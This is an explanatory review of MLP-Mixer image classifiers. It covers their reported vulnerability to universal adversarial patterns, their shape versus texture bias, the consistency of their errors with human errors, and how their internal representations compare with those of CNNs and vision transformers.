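The most important and easiest check is to measure the Mixers' accuracy in the universal-attack code without adding any pattern. If accuracy is close to 86% for Mixer-B/16, the pipeline handles clean images correctly, but if it is close to 5%, the patterns contribute little to the result.

The next check is to add random noise of equal size, raising or lowering every value by 10/255 at random. If noise alone fools the Mixers on 95% of images, either they can't tolerate changes of this size or the changes reach them on the wrong scale. Extreme sensitivity to noise is unlikely, since Mixer-B/16 classifies 47% of ImageNet-C images correctly. That figure doesn't rule it out, though, because it is an average over 15 corruptions, most of which aren't noise.

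Gradually weakening the patterns would help to distinguish between the explanations. If the patterns cause the errors, the success rate should fall towards the Mixer's normal error rate of 13.8% as the budget approaches zero. If it stays near 95%, something else is responsible.

Preprocessing is worth checking separately, although ordinary differences in it have modest effects. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, attacked a range of models, including a Mixer, and gave each its official preprocessing. Leaving out steps such as resizing and cropping exaggerated vulnerability slightly, lowering average accuracy under one attack from 87.8% to 86.2%.

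If the effect remains after all this, it needs testing on other checkpoints. Both Mixers in the 2021 study came from the same designers and were trained only on ImageNet, so a real weakness could come from that training recipe rather than from the architecture. Benz and colleagues link to their code, so most of these checks should be fairly easy to run.

### Could fixed token-mixing weights be responsible?

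If the weakness is real, one hypothesis is that it comes from token mixing, whose weights don't depend on the image. Let X be the token table of an image and D the change that the pattern makes to it. The patch embedding is linear, so D is the same for every image. Leaving out LayerNorm for simplicity, the first token-mixing layer computes

$$W_1(X+D)=W_1X+W_1D$$

The perturbation D adds the same offset, W₁D, to the hidden units for every image, so an attacker who finds a harmful offset can use it on all of them. In a ViT, the attention weights depend on both the image and the perturbation, so the same perturbation affects each image differently.

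A fixed pattern adds a constant offset in the first layer of both a Mixer and a ResNet, because both use fixed weights. This could make universal attacks on a Mixer easier, but it doesn't fit the rest of the table, where ResNet-50 withstands most patterns from ViTs and Mixers.

The hypothesis also predicts that a pattern's success depends heavily on which model it was made on. Suppose a hidden unit weights four patches by (1, −1, 1, −1). A pattern that changes them by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) shifts the unit by 0.4, while one that changes them by (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) doesn't shift it at all. With 196 patches and weights of equal size, a pattern that matches all the signs has about 14 times the effect of a typical pattern with random signs. An attacker working on a ResNet cannot match a Mixer's signs, so patterns from ResNets should be far weaker than patterns made on the Mixer itself. In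 the 2021 results, however, they are only about three points less successful.

Ye and colleagues suggest a more general theory, that universal perturbations exist because a well-trained network maps all images of a class to nearly the same internal features, so one pattern can move them all together. This could apply to any of the three families, so it also doesn't explain why the Mixer in particular would be vulnerable.

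ResMLP would be a good test of the token-mixing hypothesis because its cross-patch weights are fixed, like Mixer's, but its training recipe is different. If universal patterns from CNNs fooled ResMLP as often as they reportedly fool Mixers, fixed mixing across the whole image would become a much more plausible cause.

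## Do MLP-Mixers rely on shape or texture, and do they err like people?

When an object's shape and texture suggest different classes, an MLP-Mixer classifies it by shape more often than a ResNet-50 does and about as often as the average vision transformer. Like most of these networks, it still classifies by texture more often than by shape. Changes in training can shift this balance by much more than the difference between a Mixer and a ResNet-50. It is unknown whether Mixers misclassify the same images that people do.

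### The cue-conflict test

The standard test uses images in which shape and texture conflict. For example, a style-transfer program might give a cat's shape the texture of elephant skin. People nearly always answer "cat", while a network that classifies the image as "elephant" has relied on texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the test in 2019. Its 1,280 images combine shapes from 160 photographs with textures from 48 others, drawn from 16 everyday categories.

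ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 classes, so researchers have to convert their outputs to the 16 categories. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) averages the probabilities of all classes in a category. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) adds them up, which favours categories with many classes, such as dogs.

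If S is the number of images that a network assigns to the category of the shape, and T the number that it assigns to the category of the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{S}{S+T}$$

Shape bias is the share of shape-based answers among those that match either an image's shape or its texture, excluding all other answers. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) gives a shape bias of 22% for a ResNet-50 and 96% for people.

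Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that gives the shape answer on 30% of images and the texture answer on 50% has a shape bias of 30/80 = 37.5%. A network with 6% shape answers and 10% texture answers has the same shape bias, although it misses both cues on 84% of images.

This also happens with real networks. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet, an early CNN, once with labels and once with a self-supervised method. The two versions had almost the same shape bias, 29.8% and 29.9%, but the version trained with labels gave the shape answer on 17.5% of images and the self-supervised version on 12.6%.

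### Shape bias in 20 networks

The main source of shape-bias scores for Mixers is Morrison and colleagues, who tested 20 public models in 2021. The table shows 11 of them, in order of shape bias:

| Network | Family | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CNN | 16.1 |
| Swin-T | Transformer with local windows | 25.2 |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 26.2 |
| GoogLeNet | CNN | 28.5 |
| DeiT-Tiny | Transformer | 29.4 |
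| AlexNet | CNN | 29.8 |
| Mixer-B/16 | MLP-Mixer | 36.9 |
| Mixer-L/16 | MLP-Mixer | 38.6 |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 42.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 49.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 55.4 |

The two Mixers have an average shape bias of 37.8%, close to the 14 transformers' 37.4% and well above the four CNNs' 25.2%. But the transformers range over 30 points, from slightly below ResNet-50 to more than twice its score, so knowing that a network is a transformer does little to predict its shape bias.

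Some of this spread is unrelated to the type of architecture. DeiT-B and ViT-B/16 have essentially the same design, yet their scores differ by 7 points, presumably because of their training. DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-B differ mainly in size, and their scores differ by 13 points. The Mixer's 10.7-point lead over ResNet-50 falls between these two differences.

The ranking may arise because mixing information across the whole image from the first layer makes it easier for a network to use an object's overall shape. This would fit the scores of the Mixers and the large ViTs, and the low score of Swin-T, which at first relates only neighbouring patches. It doesn't fit DeiT-Tiny, which has whole-image attention but scores about the same as AlexNet.

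Chance in the choice of images is unlikely to explain the Mixer's lead. If about 800 of the 1,280 images produce a shape or texture answer, the standard error of a score of 37% is

$$\sqrt{0.37\times0.63/800}\approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because many images share a texture.

Differences in procedure may matter more. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports a shape bias of 21.4% for the ResNet-50 from PyTorch's model library, nearly five percentage points lower than Morrison and colleagues measured for what is probably the same network. The suspected error in their input normalisation could also have affected their Mixer and ViT scores.

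### How much does training matter?

Hermann and colleagues showed that a CNN can have a much higher shape bias without changes to its architecture. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, added one change at a time, and also tested each version on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
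| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + more frequent augmentation | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + three times as many epochs | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

Crop size matters because ordinary ImageNet training uses crops that can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. Such a crop often shows an animal's fur but not its outline, so texture is the more reliable cue.

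Reaching the highest shape bias lowered accuracy by several points, but a moderate increase need not. Another ResNet-50, trained with the augmentation used in the self-supervised method SimCLR, reached a shape bias of 40.4% and an accuracy of 76.3%. It is slightly more shape-biased than either Mixer in Morrison and colleagues' tests and about as accurate as Mixer-B/16 normally is. The Mixers' training included RandAugment, which also changes colours, so their lead over an ordinary ResNet-50 may come partly from augmentation. Testing this would require training a Mixer and a ResNet-50 with the same recipe and measuring the shape bias of both.

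CNNs also learn shapes without particular difficulty. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made up of small copies of another letter, and both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Even when a ResNet-50 had been trained on ordinary photographs, a linear classifier could identify the shape in 66% of cue-conflict images from the features just before the final average, so the network had much more information about shape than its answers suggested.

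Some evidence still suggests that architecture affects shape bias. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) trained a small ViT and a ResNet-50 with several kinds of augmentation and found much lower shape bias in the ResNet-50. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024) compared a ViT-B/16 with ConvNeXt-B, a modern CNN of similar size and the same ImageNet accuracy (85.5%), and found higher shape bias in the ViT.

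Attention itself doesn't seem to increase shape bias. When Hermann and colleagues replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention over a small neighbourhood and kept the training settings the same, shape bias fell from 23.2% to 20.2%. Because that attention was local, the experiment doesn't test whether mixing information across the whole image helps. The Mixers' results also suggest that attention isn't the cause, since Mixers have no attention but show as much shape bias as the average transformer.

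The gap between ViT and CNN also depends on the training data. Vishniakov and colleagues repeated their comparison with versions trained with CLIP, which teaches networks to match images with their captions. Both networks became more shape-biased, and the difference between them almost disappeared. The CLIP-trained ViT reached a shape bias of 46.4%. ViT-22B, a much larger transformer with 22 billion parameters, reaches 87%.

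Shape bias can even change without retraining. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images, which raised the shape bias of OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large CLIP-trained transformer, from 60% to 96%, the same as for people. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached 80% with slightly stronger blur. Blur removes fine texture but leaves large outlines visible, so the networks could use shape once texture was a weaker cue. Nobody seems to have tried this with a Mixer, though it would be easy.

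### Does the test really measure the use of shape?

In cue-conflict images, the texture covers the background as well as the object. Burgert and colleagues argue that this puts CNNs at a disadvantage, because they combine local evidence from all positions and most positions show the texture. A Mixer averages all its tokens before classifying, so it probably has the same disadvantage.

*Signal Strength and Noise* measured the effect on a ResNet-50:

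| Change to the cue-conflict images | Shape bias (%) | Images with a shape or texture answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 65.8 |
| Background texture removed | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Background texture removed and object shrunk by half | 87.7 | 57.1 |

Removing the background texture tripled ResNet-50's shape-bias score, while the network gave either the shape or the texture answer about as often as before. By this measure, the same network is strongly texture-biased or clearly shape-biased, depending on how much of the image the texture covers. Doshi and colleagues also found substantially higher scores in 86 networks when they removed the background texture.

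A different scoring method gives a different answer. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) used groups of three images to test whether a network's internal features place a cue-conflict image closer to one with the same shape or one with the same texture. A ResNet-50 placed it closer to the shape match only 2% of the time. Even with the background texture completely removed, the network favored shape only slightly.

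Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicting cues by smoothing away fine texture in ordinary photographs while keeping the edges. They then measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy, a ViT 92% and people 98%. The ResNet-50 therefore depends on texture more than people do, but it can classify most of these photographs without it. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shapes, such as the parts of an object. They also suspect that the original test overstated the human preference for shape, because participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

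Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent criticism of the cue-conflict test in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Their participants identified the shape in 78% of cue-conflict images but the texture in only 42%, so the two cues are not equally clear. They also object to restricting networks to 16 categories. With that restriction, the CNNs they tested gave the shape answer on an average of 20% of images and the texture answer on 30%. With all 1,000 classes available, these figures fell to 4% and 21%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 40% with the restriction and 16% without it.

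Kim and colleagues propose a new benchmark that shows shape and texture in separate images. The shape images are white outlines on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside an object. Instead of counting correct answers, the benchmark uses the rank r of the correct class among all the network's class scores:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the network ranks the correct class first, second and fourth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 ≈ 0.58. Shape and texture have separate sensitivities, so a network that recognises both cues well now scores differently from one that recognises neither.

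On the new benchmark, texture accounts for 49% of a basic ResNet-50's combined sensitivity, whereas its texture bias on the cue-conflict test is 77%. Swin is more sensitive to shape than a plain ViT on the new benchmark but ranks below it on the cue-conflict test. Swin-T's position near the bottom of Morrison and colleagues' ranking may therefore reflect the test images more than the network's ability to recognise shapes.

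The new benchmark has weaknesses too. Kim and colleagues judge it partly by whether it shows the effects they expect, such as a stronger preference for shape after training designed to increase it. It also uses ten categories for shape and ten different ones for texture, so the balance between the two scores depends on how hard those categories are. And it can't show which cue a network would follow if both were present. Kim and colleagues compare CNNs and transformers but don't report results for an MLP-Mixer.

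The Mixers' scores are therefore best read as a comparison on one set of images. They suggest that strong, misleading texture affects a Mixer somewhat less than an ordinary ResNet-50, but they don't show that either network mostly uses texture to classify ordinary photographs.

### Does shape bias make networks robust to corruption?

Noise and blur damage texture more than they damage outlines, so a network that relies on shape might cope better with corrupted images. Morrison and colleagues report that their more shape-biased models generally had a lower mean corruption error (mCE).

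Shape bias is weakly related to mCE. Across the 20 models, the correlation between them is −0.45, compared with −0.95 between clean accuracy and mCE. Among the 14 transformers alone, the correlation with shape bias shrinks to −0.13. Most of the overall relationship therefore seems to come from differences between the model families, which also differ in how they were trained.

Shape bias is only loosely connected to mean corruption error (mCE). Mixer-B/16 and ResNet-50 have the same mCE even though their shape biases differ by 10.7 points. Swin-T has slightly less shape bias than ResNet-50, but its mCE is almost 15 points lower.

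Experiments that change shape bias directly are more informative. Morrison and colleagues summarise one by Mummadi and colleagues (2021), who trained CNNs on ordinary photographs and either edge drawings or stylised images. The network trained with edge drawings had the highest shape bias, but the one trained with stylised images did best on corrupted images. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylised images improve robustness directly and that the increase in shape bias is a side effect.

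Two other results support this view. The blur that raised OpenCLIP's shape bias from 60% to 96% lowered its accuracy on a collection of distorted and stylised images from 78% to 72%. In Hermann and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on sketches rose with shape bias at first, then levelled off at about 31% while shape bias rose another 13.5 points. Some kinds of augmentation evidently improve both shape bias and robustness, but increasing shape bias isn't enough to make a network robust. The Mixer's higher shape bias is therefore no reason to expect it to handle corruption better than a CNN.

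### Measuring whether two observers make the same errors

Error consistency is more general than shape bias, which describes one preference. It measures whether two observers, such as a person and a network, find the same images difficult. The two agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong.

Accurate observers agree often even if they have nothing in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. For observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, this is

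$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa, is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where c_obs is the share of images on which they actually agree. Suppose that both observers are right on 80% of images. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and negative values mean less than chance.

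In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa for two equally accurate observers as the share of images on which one could be copying the other while answering independently on the rest. In the example, copying on 25% of images and agreeing by chance on 68% of the remaining 75% gives the observed agreement, 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.76.

Kappa is harder to interpret when the observers' accuracies differ. If one observer is right on 95% of images and the other on 60%, they must disagree on at least 35% and so can agree on at most 65%. Chance alone gives 59% agreement, so kappa can't exceed (0.65 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.15. A low kappa may then reflect a difference in accuracy rather than a difference in which images are hard.

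### Do CNNs and transformers err like people?

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard CNNs with ten people who saw each cue-conflict image for a fifth of a second. They also tested CORnet-S, a network that has feedback connections and is modelled on the primate visual system.

| Observers compared on cue-conflict images | Kappa |
|---|---|
| People with one another | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and people | 0.080 |
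| ResNet-50 and people | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and people | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

The networks agreed with people only slightly more than expected by chance, but they agreed strongly with one another. The highest agreement between any two networks, 0.793, was between two CNNs with different designs and very different depths. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and CNNs probably use different strategies.

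The low kappa values on cue-conflict images may mostly reflect shape bias. If only the shape answer counts as correct, ResNet-50 is right on roughly 13% of the images, judging by Hermann and colleagues' results, and people are right on 78%, as Kim and colleagues found. With those accuracies, kappa can't exceed about 0.08, so ResNet-50's 0.068 would already be close to the maximum. This calculation is only approximate because the accuracies come from other experiments.

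Unequal accuracy can't explain everything, though. Geirhos and colleagues also found a clear gap on ordinary photographs, where people and CNNs are both right about 96% of the time, although kappa is less reliable with so few errors. On black silhouettes, the CNNs' errors were closer to those of people, and the more accurate a CNN was, the more consistent its errors were with people's.

Tuli and colleagues extended the comparison to vision transformers, again with cue-conflict images. They tested four ViTs and one ResNet-50, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The ViTs had higher shape bias and higher kappa with people than the ResNet-50, so at first they looked more human-like.

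Kappa ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, however. Suppose that a person and a network misclassify the same ten photographs of cars, and the person calls them all trucks while the network calls them all clocks. Kappa treats these errors as identical. Tuli and colleagues therefore also compared how often each category was mistaken for each of the other 15, which gives 16 × 15 = 240 kinds of error. They converted the counts into two probability distributions, p for the network and q for people, and measured the distance between them:

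$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D(q\,\|\,m)},\qquad D(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

Here m is the average of the two distributions. The distance is zero if they are the same and largest if they have no kind of error in common.

By this measure, which compares the particular confusions each made, the ResNet was closer to people than the ViTs were. This is compatible with the other result, that the ViTs' errors fell on more of the same images as people's errors. The measure spreads the errors on about a thousand images over 240 categories, so many of the counts must be small.

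Tuli and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet and a ViT on images with changes such as blur, noise and distorted colours. Shape bias rose in both networks, but the ResNet's errors became less like people's, as its kappa with people fell and its distance from them grew. The ViT showed no significant change in either measure.

### Larger models and the uncertainty of kappa

Newer networks make errors that are more consistent with people's. Wolff and colleagues used a public benchmark called model-vs-human, which has 17 sets of distorted, stylised or otherwise altered images. The benchmark's kappa is averaged over all 17 sets, so it isn't comparable with the cue-conflict values above. Imagen, in the fourth row of the table, is an image generator that researchers adapted for classification.

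| | Shape bias (%) | Kappa with people | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 0.43 | 72 |
| ViT-22B | 87 | 0.26 | 80 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 60 | 0.28 | 78 |
| Imagen | 99 | 0.31 | 71 |
| OpenCLIP, images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 91 | 0.35 | 75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 96 | 0.37 | 72 |

ViT-22B has much more shape bias than OpenCLIP but a slightly lower kappa, so here too the two measures don't rise together.

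*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found that Imagen's errors were more like people's than those of any other model tested. One explanation was that learning to generate images leads to more human-like vision. Wolff and colleagues point to a simpler one, that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. OpenCLIP surpassed Imagen's kappa when given images reduced in the same way.

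They suggest that blur helps because people also lose fine detail when they see an image for only a fifth of a second. Part of the gain may come from matched accuracy, since blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to exactly the human level, and kappa can reach its highest values only when two observers are equally accurate.

Small differences in kappa mean little, however. Klein and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark's results for 52 networks by repeatedly resampling the images and recalculating every score. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than with any network. But when the networks were ranked by kappa, each network's 95% confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, since kappa becomes unstable when an observer is almost always right or almost always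 wrong.

No human error-consistency score is known for an MLP-Mixer or a ResMLP. The Mixers' shape bias is a poor substitute, because training can raise a network's shape bias while making its errors less like people's. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, judge even closely studied networks to be only "promising—but not yet adequate".

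The missing measurement would be fairly easy to make, because the benchmark's images and human answers are public. The most informative comparison would be between a Mixer, a ViT and a ResNet with the same training recipe and similar accuracy. But the confidence intervals are wide, so the benchmark may be too small to detect anything but a large difference between the models.

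## Do MLP-Mixers learn the same internal representations as other networks?

The final-layer representations of MLP-Mixers aren't clearly different from those of CNNs and vision transformers. However, ResMLP and gMLP, two similar architectures, tend to share adversarial weaknesses with plain vision transformers and not with ResNets. There is little evidence about the Mixer itself, because most studies of internal representations cover only CNNs and transformers.

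### How CKA compares two layers

Comparing two layers neuron by neuron rarely works. The layers may have different numbers of neurons, and the fifth neuron in one network has no natural counterpart in another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, therefore compare how two layers arrange the same images, using a score called centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be the layers' activation tables, with one row per image and one column per neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

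$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The same score results from measuring how similar each pair of images is within each layer and then checking how far the two layers agree about this. It runs from 0 to 1.

Take three images and three layers:

| | Layer X | Layer Y | Layer Z |
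|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 3) |
| Dog | (1, −1) | 1 | (1, −3) |
| Car | (−2, 0) | −2 | (−2, 0) |

In layer X, one neuron separates the animals from the car and the other separates the cat from the dog. Layer Y has only the animal–car neuron. Layer Z has the same two neurons as X, but its cat–dog neuron responds three times as strongly. The scores are

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{6^2}{\sqrt{40}\times 6}\approx 0.95,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(X,Z)=\frac{6^2+6^2}{\sqrt{40}\times\sqrt{360}}=0.6$$

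Layers X and Y look almost identical, although Y lacks the information needed to distinguish the cat from the dog. Layer Z looks much less like X, even though it contains the same information as X and a later layer could cancel the difference by dividing some weights by three.

Rotating a layer's activations, which includes reordering its neurons, doesn't affect CKA because it doesn't change the distances between images. Scaling all the activations by the same factor doesn't affect it either. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately left CKA sensitive to other linear changes, such as the one between X and Z. They prove that a score unaffected by all invertible linear changes can't distinguish between layers with at least as many neurons as there are images, which is common in CNNs. They also found that activations vary most in similar directions across networks trained from different random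 starting weights, and CKA gives these directions the most weight.

The drawback is that small but important differences barely show up, as with layer Y. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* that two representations can be similar overall but contain different features, or contain related features without being similar overall.

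Skip connections make high CKA scores even easier to get. Suppose a block's input is layer Y plus a second neuron that outputs zero for all three images. The skip connection copies the animal–car neuron, and the block adds the cat–dog distinction to the second neuron. The output is layer X, so CKA between input and output is 0.95, even though the block added all the information that the network has for telling cats from dogs.

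### Uniform layers in ViTs and stages in ResNets

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) computed CKA between all pairs of layers in four ViTs and two ResNets, most of them trained on JFT-300M. Early and late layers were highly similar in the ViTs but much less similar in the ResNets, which had distinct stages.

The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The ViT's last layers were unlike any part of the ResNet, probably because they mostly process the class token.

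Skip connections were essential to the ViTs' uniform pattern. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs without skip connections in one block, the layers before that block had little similarity to the layers after it. Accuracy fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network, so the pattern of CKA scores can change greatly with a fairly small change in performance.

Like a ViT, a Mixer has a constant width, a patch grid and skip connections, so its layers would probably also have highly similar representations. That alone wouldn't mean that token mixing and attention produce the same features.

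The last layers could look different, because a Mixer has no class token and instead averages its tokens, as a ResNet averages its positions. Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT with this kind of averaging. In a standard ViT, even the last block's tokens are most similar to the image patches at their own positions, but averaging weakened this link considerably. A linear classifier could then recognise the object from a single late token about as well as from all of them. If Mixers behave the same way, their last layers may resemble a ResNet's more than a standard ViT's do, because of the averaging rather than token mixing.

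Training data also affects late layers more than early ones. A ViT trained on 3% of JFT-300M had early layers very similar to those of a ViT trained on the full set, but the late layers needed much more data to become similar. A difference between the late layers of two public checkpoints may therefore come from their pre-training.

Newer results show how much CKA can vary even between related networks. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) compares two recent architectures, VMamba and MambaOut, and finds high similarity in the early stages but low similarity in the last. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compares many CNNs and finds an average score of 0.45, with a range from 0.32 to 0.57. A score of 0.45 between a Mixer and a ResNet would therefore not be evidence that the Mixer is unusual.

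### Local and global patterns in the early blocks

Raghu and colleagues tested whether a ViT learns different early features than a ResNet because its attention covers longer distances than the ResNet's local filters. They grouped the attention heads in a ViT's first block by how far they attend. Heads that attend to nearby patches produced features similar to those in a ResNet's early layers, and the similarity fell steadily as the distance grew.

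Large ViTs learned such local heads only with enough data. When Raghu and colleagues trained them on ImageNet alone, the early layers did not learn to attend locally, and the networks were much less accurate.

The Mixer's early token-mixing units show a similar combination of local and global patterns. Tolstikhin and colleagues drew each unit's 196 incoming weights as a 14 by 14 picture, for the first three blocks of a Mixer-B/16 trained on JFT-300M.

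Many of the units form pairs with opposite weights, so that one is positive where the other is negative. CNNs learn such pairs too. A property of GELU shows why they are useful. GELU multiplies its input a by Φ(a), the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and since Φ(a) + Φ(−a) = 1,

$$\mathrm{GELU}(a)-\mathrm{GELU}(-a)=a\,\Phi(a)+a\,\Phi(-a)=a$$

A single unit mostly suppresses negative values, but with a pair, the next matrix can recover both the sign and strength of the pattern by subtracting one output from the other.

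The resemblance to CNN filters is limited, because a weight in a CNN's first layer applies to a single pixel, while a weight in the Mixer's first token-mixing layer applies to a whole patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The pictures therefore show how the Mixer combines places in the image but not which textures or edges it detects there. Tolstikhin and colleagues also note that the patterns depend on the training settings. Most robustness tests used Mixers trained on ImageNet alone. If those Mixers resemble the large ViTs in Raghu and colleagues' experiment, they may have fewer local units than the pictures suggest.

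### Studies of many networks that include Mixers

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* is the most recent comparison to include Mixers. It covers 162 networks, nine of them from the Mixer family, and uses 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each network, the researchers took the features just before the classifier and used them to measure how similar every pair of photographs was. They then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might have high weights for food and another for red objects.

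To see whether a dimension w from one network recurs in another, they matched the two networks' dimensions one to one and scored each matched pair (w, v) by

$$s(w,v)=\frac{(w^{\top}v)^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

The average of this score over all other networks, corrected for chance, is the dimension's universality. The highest value was 0.54.

The researchers then compared 64 networks trained to classify standard ImageNet: 34 CNNs, 21 transformers, six Mixers and three hybrids. Architecture had no statistically significant effect on universality (p = 0.33 after correction for multiple tests). It explained an estimated 7% of the variation, but the confidence interval reaches 29%, so a moderate effect remains possible. With only six Mixers, a difference specific to them would be especially hard to detect.

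Mixers and CNNs could have the same average universality score and still differ in which dimensions they share with other networks. The score measures how often a network's dimensions recur across the whole collection, and 99 of the 162 networks are CNNs.

The networks also seem to share broad object categories but differ in much of the rest of what they learn. Human raters usually recognised a common object or concept in the most universal dimensions, but found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal ones. Both kinds of dimension contributed about equally to a network's similarity table.

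Comparisons with the brain support the same conclusion. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* tests how well the features of 72 networks predict activity in 16 visual regions of the human brain. The lack of convolution in transformers and Mixers made very little difference to the fit, but the task a network was trained on had a clear effect.

Similar brain scores are weak evidence that two networks have similar layers, though. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) finds that networks with the same architecture but different training can predict brain activity about equally well yet have very different intermediate layers.

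*Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks* (2022) estimates, layer by layer, how the representations of each class are distributed in a 12-block ViT and a 12-block Mixer. The early layers of both looked unremarkable, as they do in ResNets, but the distributions changed in deeper layers. These findings are preliminary because training enough ViTs and Mixers to repeat all the ResNet experiments would have been too expensive.

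### Can one network use another's layers?

Model stitching tests similarity more directly. Researchers take the lower layers of network B and the upper layers of network A, and train only a simple connecting layer S between them:

$$\text{stitched}(x)=A_{\text{upper}}\big(S(B_{\text{lower}}(x))\big)$$

If the combination is nearly as accurate as A, then B's lower layers contain the information that A's upper layers use, in a form that a simple transformation can convert. Stitching and CKA can disagree. In the earlier example, layer Z could replace layer X perfectly after stitching and layer Y could not, even though Y has the higher CKA score with X. *KLAS* (2026) cites a systematic comparison that found no correlation between common similarity scores, including CKA, and the accuracy of stitched networks.

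*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) applies model stitching to CNNs and to ViTs. *KLAS* says it stitched networks of different architectures, but *NinaXander* (2026) says the networks shared one architecture and differed in random seed, width or training. The 2021 paper's appendix supports *NinaXander*'s description, since the two CNNs usually had the same design.

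Nobody seems to have run a stitching experiment with an MLP-Mixer, although ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 would suit one well. Their tokens have the same width, so the 768 by 768 matrix that the 2021 paper uses to connect ViTs would fit without changes. The same matrix would apply to every token, so it couldn't make up for poor token mixing by moving information between patches. The ViT's class token would complicate the experiment, but a ViT trained with average pooling instead would avoid this problem.

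### What would count as a different solution?

Two networks can classify every test image the same way and still have different decision boundaries, the borders in the space of possible images where the classification changes. Suppose images have two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in natural images. Network f classifies an image as "cat" if x₁ > 0, and network g does so if x₁ + x₂ > 0. They agree on all natural images.

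An attacker can change each feature of the cat image (1, 1) by up to 1.1. To fool f, the attacker changes only x₁, which gives (−0.1, 1). Network g still classifies this image as a cat because the sum is 0.9. To fool g, the attacker lowers both features, which gives (−0.1, −0.1) and also fools f. The two networks therefore respond differently to attacks, even though they classify the test images the same way.

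Conversely, two networks whose layers X and Z have a CKA of 0.6 can still give the same answer to every possible image if the next layer cancels the difference.

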